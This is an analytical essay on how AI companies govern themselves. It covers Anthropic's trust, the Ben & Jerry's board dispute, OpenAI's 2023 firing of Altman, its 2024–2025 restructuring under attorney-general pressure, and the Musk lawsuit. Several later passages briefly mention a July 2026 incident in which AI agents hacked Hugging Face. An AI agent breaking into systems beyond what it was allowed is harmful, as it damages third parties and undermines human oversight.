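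Anthropic's solution shows how hard it is for a company to govern itself. Trustees who own no stake in the company elect most of its directors. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and certain large stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Those stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let it profit from something dangerous.

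The lack of an enforcer affected OpenAI's original charity as much as the later arrangement, since both had a board that chose its own members. It mattered less in 2015 only because the directors faced less temptation. But the lack of an enforcer does not explain why Toner and McCauley lost, because they did act. They had no way to make their decision hold, and a prosecutor ready to punish lazy directors would not have helped them. Tallarita's worry applies better to quieter failures, such as the directors' apparent inaction over the missing computing power.

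Regulation would also have helped the 2023 board. If the law had imposed the same safety rules on Microsoft, OpenAI's employees could not have escaped them by moving there. Common rules would also answer Levitz's objection, which Fried and Reiter share, that less careful rivals will take over whatever a careful company gives up. This is probably the best argument for the regulation Toner and McCauley proposed, and it holds even if they handled the firing badly.

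### Ben & Jerry's and the opposite danger

Most critics fear that mission-minded directors will be too weak, but Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much. They looked for companies where self-appointed people could overrule profit-seeking investors for a mission that conflicted sharply with profit, and found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's an 11-member board whose nine independent directors would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled the finances and operations, while the board was responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity of the brand". For about twenty years the two sides kept their quarrels private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close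 a factory in Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because the directors objected to sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Israeli law did not let the manufacturer stop selling there while still selling elsewhere in the country. Unilever's chief executive for the brand added a promise to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel by other means, and the directors publicly disowned it. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. A year later Unilever gave the manufacturer, Avi Zinger, permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

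The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new company imposed a term limit that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where firing Altman put the whole company at risk, and he ended up back in charge while safety-minded people left.

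| | Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | OpenAI under the 2019 arrangement | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who protects the mission | Nine directors who choose their successors | The charity's directors, who choose their successors | Trustees who choose their successors |
| What they control | Social mission and brand | The whole company | Four of seven board seats |
| Whether investors can remove them | No, or so both sides assumed until 2025 | No | Yes, by a large enough majority |
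| Open conflict with investors | From 2021, for more than four years | Five days in November 2023 | None so far |

The comparison is illuminating, but it rests on two failures that Fried and Reiter make look more clear-cut than they were. They say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. Almost $10 billion of that loss came in the month of the announcement, when Unilever also published disappointing results, and the news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. The directors also won some concessions. In a settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups, and later to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds or their growers, although the directors say it did not fully keep these promises. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper covers, and he and Reiter thank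 Summers, among many others, for comments.

The former directors count Murati among the most safety-minded people who left, but she had worked to bring Altman back. Kahn's sources also said she was among the executives involved in refusing the Superalignment team computing power. The firing did not clearly cause the 2024 departures, either. Several people who left were unhappy about computing power or OpenAI's priorities and might have gone anyway.

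Ben & Jerry's is also evidence against the idea that such boards always give in. Its directors had far less legal control than OpenAI's, yet they fought a much larger owner for over four years, while OpenAI's directors gave in after five days. The most likely reason is that nobody could take the ice cream business elsewhere. No rival offered to hire the entire staff, and Unilever could only bargain, go to court or get rid of the brand. A charity might therefore keep control of a company for much longer if the staff could not move so easily.

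### Four people whom nobody elected

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas object to the board's power even when it works. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, they write that it is "alarming" for a company, its staff and the rest of humanity to be at the mercy of four directors, who had then explained themselves only vaguely. OpenAI claimed to act for all of humanity, but the public could neither choose nor remove its directors.

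If the firing had succeeded and OpenAI had become more careful, most criticisms of the board would disappear, but four people would still have made a decision of enormous public importance in secret.

Investors have less to complain about than the public, which never agreed to any terms. OpenAI had warned investors in its documents to treat any investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The objection would be stronger if the directors had lost to people who were more accountable. They lost to a chief executive, a staff with valuable equity and Microsoft, none of whom the public had chosen either. The directors at least had a legal duty to a public purpose. But Landemore and Tasioulas are right that such a duty is a poor substitute for an explanation, and McCauley, Toner and their colleagues explained very little while an explanation could still have affected the outcome.

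### More power for investors, governments or the public

All these critics think OpenAI's arrangement was unstable, but their remedies would pull it in opposite directions.

Fried and Reiter favour a check that investors can use. Anthropic has one, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". A large majority of its stockholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors they chose. Anthropic has not published how large the majority must be, but its advisers say the requirement rises over time. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is plainly in danger, if only because they would fear public anger and government intervention. They admit that the switch also makes trustees more likely to do too little, and that they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's fully protected directors.

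But danger is seldom obvious in advance, so OpenAI's founders wanted a board that could act on a suspicion. A kill switch gives the final decision to investors, whom Toner and McCauley thought a board must be able to resist. Investors might also become more willing to use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, 2026, to sell shares to the public. Its seven founders each held slightly less than 2% of the company early that year, and a share sale would probably reduce their stakes. Small shareholders, who Hart and Zingales say feel no responsibility for the result, would then hold more of the votes.

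Toner, McCauley, Tallarita, and Lostri and her co-authors would give governments more power. Their approach would not depend on any one company's directors, but an article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, warns that regulators may understand AI much less well than the companies do, that they may come to serve the industry's interests, and that companies can move research to another country.

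Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a laboratory's public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent, as some government agencies are designed to be. The Superalignment team was far from independent, because it competed for chips with products run by the same executives who decided how many chips it got. An independent safety team would need a budget that those executives could not cut, and perhaps a leader they could not fire. This would fix a weakness in OpenAI's board, which relied on managers to inform it and carry out its orders, but it would not have stopped the staff from leaving for Microsoft.

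Landemore and Tasioulas trust neither appointed directors nor what they call the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". They want a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. Landemore is known for advocating assemblies of randomly selected citizens. Such an assembly would have more democratic standing than four directors, but it would still need the people who own the computers to accept its decisions.

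Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) goes further and proposes changing who owns AI. It would place AI under a variety of purpose trusts, which are set up to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. The trusts could have different public aims, but all would put profit second. Removing profit-seeking owners would address one source of pressure on OpenAI's board, though the trusts would still need money for computers and to keep scarce researchers.

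Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, so the legal form alone does not determine whom it serves. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue it, so one meant to put the public first would have to name an enforcer who loses something when the company is reckless, and pay that enforcer's legal fees.

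## The fight over nonprofit control from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, seven months after Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance could not withstand profit incentives, the board that had replaced theirs proposed to end the charity's control of OpenAI's business. The earlier directors had fought to use that control in 2023 and lost. Two state attorneys general resisted the proposal, and in October 2025 OpenAI settled for an arrangement in which the charity kept some of its old powers and lost others. People who think OpenAI had a workable safeguard and abandoned it rely heavily on this episode.

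### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". OpenAI's nonprofit would swap its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, hire its own staff, and fund work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been one of the richest charities in history, but it would have had no more say over OpenAI's AI than any other minority shareholder.

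OpenAI's main reason for wanting to change its structure was money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, and by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. It also complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission" and made it hard for the charity to do much besides control the company.

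The complaint about investors' interests is odd, because OpenAI had advertised this feature in 2019. It also overstates the problem. A charity's directors may consider investors' interests whenever doing so helps the mission, but they can't put those interests ahead of it.

Investors had set deadlines for the change. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported that those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 might demand it back with 10% interest if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Of the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in the spring of 2025, $20 billion depended on converting by the end of that year. According to Lovely, investors reportedly began asking for the change after the board fired Altman. Altman was reinstated, but the firing had reminded investors that the directors had no obligation to them.

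Rose Chan Loui, a lawyer who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, made the best case for letting the charity sell its control, though she agreed that this control might be priceless. She made it in late 2024 in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. The charity had about $19 million in assets and a part-time volunteer board, while the business was worth about $157 billion. The charity's original employees had moved to the company, so hardly anyone was left to speak for the charity. If the board had already lost practical control in November 2023, a foundation with perhaps $40 billion to give away might be the best outcome the charity could still get.

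Wiblin doubted that money could replace control. Foundations concerned with AI already struggled to find good uses for more than a few billion dollars, and most of the important decisions happened inside the companies. If the charity received only shares it could not sell, it might also be unable to spend anything until OpenAI was a mature business, and AGI might already exist by then.

Former staff objected as soon as the plan appeared. Miles Brundage saw "red flags" and worried that having a well-funded charity alongside it would leave OpenAI too free to become a normal company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Jan Leike wrote that this was not what he had signed up for.

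### What OpenAI had told its staff

On April 11, 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to let them file a brief opposing the plan. They had worked there at various times between 2018 and 2024, most of them in AI safety or policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders were among them. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group.

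The former employees said OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit them. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) describes their account of an all-hands meeting around the end of 2020, at which Altman called the charity's oversight "critical" to putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. Dario Amodei and several colleagues were leaving around then, so Altman had a particular reason to reassure the people who stayed. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some staff had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight.

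Their account of what they heard is credible because it matches what OpenAI announced in 2019 and what Altman told the Senate in 2023. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation. The point about consistency is fair, but Anthropic never promised its staff that a charity would control it.

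The twelve former employees' most specific argument was about OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that was close to AGI. If such a rival were a few months ahead, OpenAI's shareholders would benefit most from the company racing to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety, while a board with a duty to humanity could order the company to stop. Rivals and governments have reason to believe the promise only if such a board is in charge. Without one, the former employees wrote, OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the clause. This argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI is honest, because it depends on who would have to approve giving up the race.

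Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in a separate declaration, calling the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov works at Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

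Markov's claim fits badly with the rest of the case. If the Charter never restrained anything, OpenAI had no safeguard to abandon in 2024. The two are compatible if the legal power was real but nobody had used it to slow the company down, which is roughly what the board's history suggests. In that case, the plan would have removed an unused power, and the value of that power depends on whether anyone would have used it later.

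The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because it consisted of factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her. The former employees had more success elsewhere.

### The appeal to the attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when OpenAI's intentions first became public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

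Two groups lobbied the attorneys general for somewhat different things. In January 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, which later grew to around 50 organisations, asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI. Its members worried mainly that billions of dollars in charitable assets would pass into private hands, and they wanted an independent valuation of those assets. OpenAI responded in April by convening advisers on its future giving, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta. Orson Aguilar, a coalition leader, called this "a calculated PR stunt".

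The other group thought the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price. The signatories of Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) included ten former OpenAI employees who had left in the previous seven years, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who had coined the term "amoral drift", also signed. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They argued that no sum would buy the nonprofit as much influence over the technology as it already had.

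They also explained that the attorneys general could sue the charity's directors for neglecting the mission. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders, who usually favor profit, can directly sue directors for getting the balance between purpose and profit wrong. The plan would therefore have ended the attorneys general's role as the public's representative, along with the board's control.

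The signatories had an answer to the argument that OpenAI needed to win the race against China. If the goal was for an American company to win, OpenAI could offer its computers and staff to another one, much as its Charter envisaged. This seems logically right, though I doubt any company's leaders would find it attractive. The signatories' question to Altman was harder to avoid. He had told the Senate in May 2023 that these safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and they asked what had turned them into obstacles by September 2024.

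The group conceded that the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, so it also wanted the board to have its own staff, a budget, relevant expertise and regular information from the company. The directors in 2023 had almost none of these.

### The reversal and the October 2025 terms

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) dropped the most disputed part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman told employees that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". The capped-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, without caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one laboratory might dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

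Negotiations over the details took almost six more months. Delaware hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. OpenAI completed the deal on October 28, and the charity took the name OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2025) quoted Bonta as saying that he would not oppose the plan in court because he had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

The table compares the three arrangements and draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which four of the plan's critics published a month later.

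| | 2019 arrangement | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The charity's board | The company's board | The company's board, which the foundation appoints |
| If profit and mission conflict | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not reserved | Not reserved |
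| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps expected to go | No caps |
| The charity's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Attorneys general | Could oversee the charity's running of the whole business | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversee the foundation's powers and 20 specific concessions |

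The foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give the foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or create new shares that vote on directors.

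Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director without the foundation's support would take about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 ÷ 74), including most of Microsoft's. That would be difficult, though it will become easier if new share sales dilute the foundation. OpenAI's investors therefore have a limited form of the check that Fried and Reiter favour, which they lacked in 2023.

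The safety terms are in one respect stricter than anything OpenAI's founders wrote for a company with investors. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.

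California's agreement leaves the committee's authority partly unclear because it defines that authority partly by reference to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published. The agreement also commits the company to "publish" the Charter, which is weaker than writing the stop-and-assist promise into its certificate of incorporation.

California and Delaware also got continuing rights to oversee the arrangement. In California, senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's board must be available twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a deal, at the foundation's expense, and take disputes under the agreement to court in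 San Francisco.

### What the charity saved and lost

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped write both the April letter and the November statement. He thinks the public did well compared with the December 2024 plan, because the foundation kept a say over safety and who runs the company. But he considers the result close to a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI was supposed to be in 2015.

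In the November statement, Whitmer and his co-authors called the loss of the charity's right to govern AGI "poignant". Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft had no rights to AGI technology, so the charity could have decided not to sell it, or even given it to a public body. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights last until 2032. The foundation could still block an unsafe system, but it would find it much harder to keep a safe one off the market on the grounds that the benefits should go to everyone.

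The financial part of the deal is harder to judge. Some of the rise from $30 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's growth. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, a 9–19% stake would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the larger stake added about $35–85 billion. But the charity gave up all profits above the caps, and OpenAI has never disclosed the total of those caps.

This rough example of the trade assumes that investors and employees would have hit their caps once OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion in total, and that the charity would have received 2% up to that point and everything afterwards. It leaves out the warrant.

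| Total OpenAI ever pays out | Charity's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation is better off under the new terms unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. Wherever the caps really were, the new terms pay the foundation more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company and less if it becomes far more valuable than any company in history. The founders designed the caps for the second case, in which AGI makes whoever owns it extremely rich.

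The warrant is meant to give some of that back. If OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which implies a company worth roughly $5 trillion or more, the foundation gets extra shares. OpenAI calls the amount "significant" but has not disclosed it. Whitmer and his colleagues worry that the warrant also gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed, even though its committee is supposed to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

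### Whether OpenAI had to give up control

In October 2025 OpenAI got its ordinary shares and removed the caps, while the foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI closed the deal about two months before the first investor deadline. If it had needed to end the charity's control to raise the money, its leaders could have said they were forced to choose between the mission and the structure.

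The signatories of the April letter had already noted that OpenAI kept citing investors' dislike of its complicated capital structure but never explained why simplifying it required taking control away from the board. OpenAI could have removed the caps and left the board in charge. The December 2024 plan is therefore the clearest evidence that OpenAI's leaders tried to abandon a safeguard they could have kept while still raising the money.

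I find this convincing about the plan, but less so about the whole arrangement. In October 2025 investors accepted a much weaker form of nonprofit control, in which the company's own board runs the business and the foundation decides mainly about safety. They might have refused the full control of 2019. The directors themselves had proposed the change, and some of them had joined after the employees' revolt. Chan Loui's argument that the directors had already lost practical control, and were selling a right they could no longer exercise, still needs an answer.

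Under the new terms in 2025, the attorneys general kept OpenAI from removing nonprofit control altogether, and the staff did not leave for Microsoft. The right to control the company was therefore still worth defending, even after a board had failed to use it. But defending that right against a proposed change is easier than using it to refuse a profitable product, and the attorneys general never tried to make OpenAI refuse one.

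### Musk v. Altman and the founding promise

Musk's lawsuit might have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI broke its word. He had given OpenAI about $44 million, and argued that it had accepted the money for a charity and then used it to build a business for private gain. In May 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let others proceed. Musk had also alleged fraud, but the case that went to trial in April 2026 was largely about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves.

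Elon Musk was an awkward defender of OpenAI's founding promise. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla, and by 2026 he owned a competitor. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from its board.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. A claim filed after the legal deadline, called the statute of limitations, fails even if it is true, so OpenAI won without a finding on whether it had kept its promise. The testimony about Altman's honesty and the 2023 firing is useful evidence, but the verdict is not evidence about either.

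The case shows a problem with relying on donors to enforce a charity's purpose. A donor may be slow to notice a change, hesitate to sue, or have a business rivalry that makes his motives suspect. The attorneys general had none of these difficulties. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025 and obtained through negotiation most of what Musk later won.

### The first year of the new arrangement

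The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen as saying that the nonprofit's control under the new arrangement "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 firing is a partial exception, since the directors dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty and then had to take him back.

The main structural worry is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025 all the foundation's directors except Kolter also became directors of the company. They owe their duty to the mission alone when they vote as foundation directors, but they must also consider shareholders when they vote as company directors on anything other than safety. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of them are the same people who would make that decision. OpenAI says it chose this overlap "to avoid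 fragmented governance", and it does help the foundation's directors know what the company is doing.

OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only the foundation. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. Whitmer and his colleagues had asked in November 2025 for a new independent director with expertise in the foundation's safety duties. Christiano fit that description, and few people have more expertise in that area.

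Even so, Christiano's appointment did less to separate the boards than the wording of California's agreement suggests. Under that agreement, "at least one current" foundation director would move to serving only the foundation, and OpenAI had described this as a transition for an existing director. Christiano was new, so nobody had to give up a seat on the company's board. Delaware required only that two directors sit on the foundation's board alone, a condition OpenAI plainly met. OpenAI had also added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors now serve on both boards, and the other two, Christiano and Kolter, would need four more votes for a majority.

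In October 2026 critics marked the first anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that on governance OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The critics suspected that OpenAI had appointed Christiano for publicity, because it did so during the uproar over the agents that had hacked Hugging Face that July. Publicity may explain the timing, but Christiano has the same vote whatever OpenAI's motives were.

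Their evidence on conflicts of interest is more troubling. About two months after the October agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but California's agreement lets the company's own board decide who qualifies. By Lovely's count in April 2025, at least seven of ten directors or their spouses had significant investments in companies doing business with OpenAI. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, and Taylor has said he will step aside when he has a conflict, but they make it harder to trust these people to decide when the company should give up money for its mission.

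The critics overstated two of their claims about safety. They wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, had closed in 2024. Closing the other two, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, was still bad, particularly because OpenAI closed Preparedness shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The critics also said the agreement requires the foundation to staff its safety committee properly. It has no such rule, but it does require the company to lend the foundation staff and resources free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is reasonable. If the committee is short of help, the directors have the power to get more and have not used it.

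A few part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees. Whitmer and his colleagues had asked for full-time staff and outside experts for the committee from the start. Without such staff and experts, the committee would depend on managers about as heavily as the 2023 board did, though it would have better legal rights.

OpenAI takes a far more favourable view. When the deal closed, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that it preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and that the changes the attorneys general had asked for made OpenAI better. He also announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. He argued that the foundation and the company would succeed together, since a more valuable company gives the foundation more to spend. That is true of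 most decisions, but the foundation's control was supposed to matter when the mission requires OpenAI to earn less.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. The request fits Toner and McCauley's conclusion that companies need outside rules, though OpenAI could have adopted many of these measures without waiting for a law.

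### Why outsiders succeeded where the board had not

The original design depended on directors who would put the mission first, and it made little provision for directors who decided to give up control. When they proposed to do so in December 2024, no employee, donor or investor had a clear legal right to stop them, but the attorneys general did. They had supervised OpenAI since its founding, so the law had always provided an outside enforcer. Tallarita's doubt that such officials have time for the job was too pessimistic in this case.

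The attorneys general also had a practical advantage over the 2023 board. Investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a quick restructuring, while the attorneys general had no deadline, so delay hurt only OpenAI. OpenAI's dependence on investors, which had helped defeat the board, therefore strengthened the attorneys general. They were also not vulnerable to the threat of resignations that employees had used against the directors.

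But the attorneys general were responding to a single large transaction that OpenAI had publicly announced. Most of the failures in this history were smaller and happened in private. OpenAI did not have to notify California before refusing computing power to the Superalignment team or putting a lifelong ban on criticism into an exit contract. The quarterly meetings might reveal such things if the officials know what to ask and have staff who understand the answers. California's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which became public in September 2026, is the first serious test of whether its oversight covers more than corporate paperwork.

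The agreement also keeps one of the old weaknesses. The foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. California would presumably get 21 days' notice and could then go to court.
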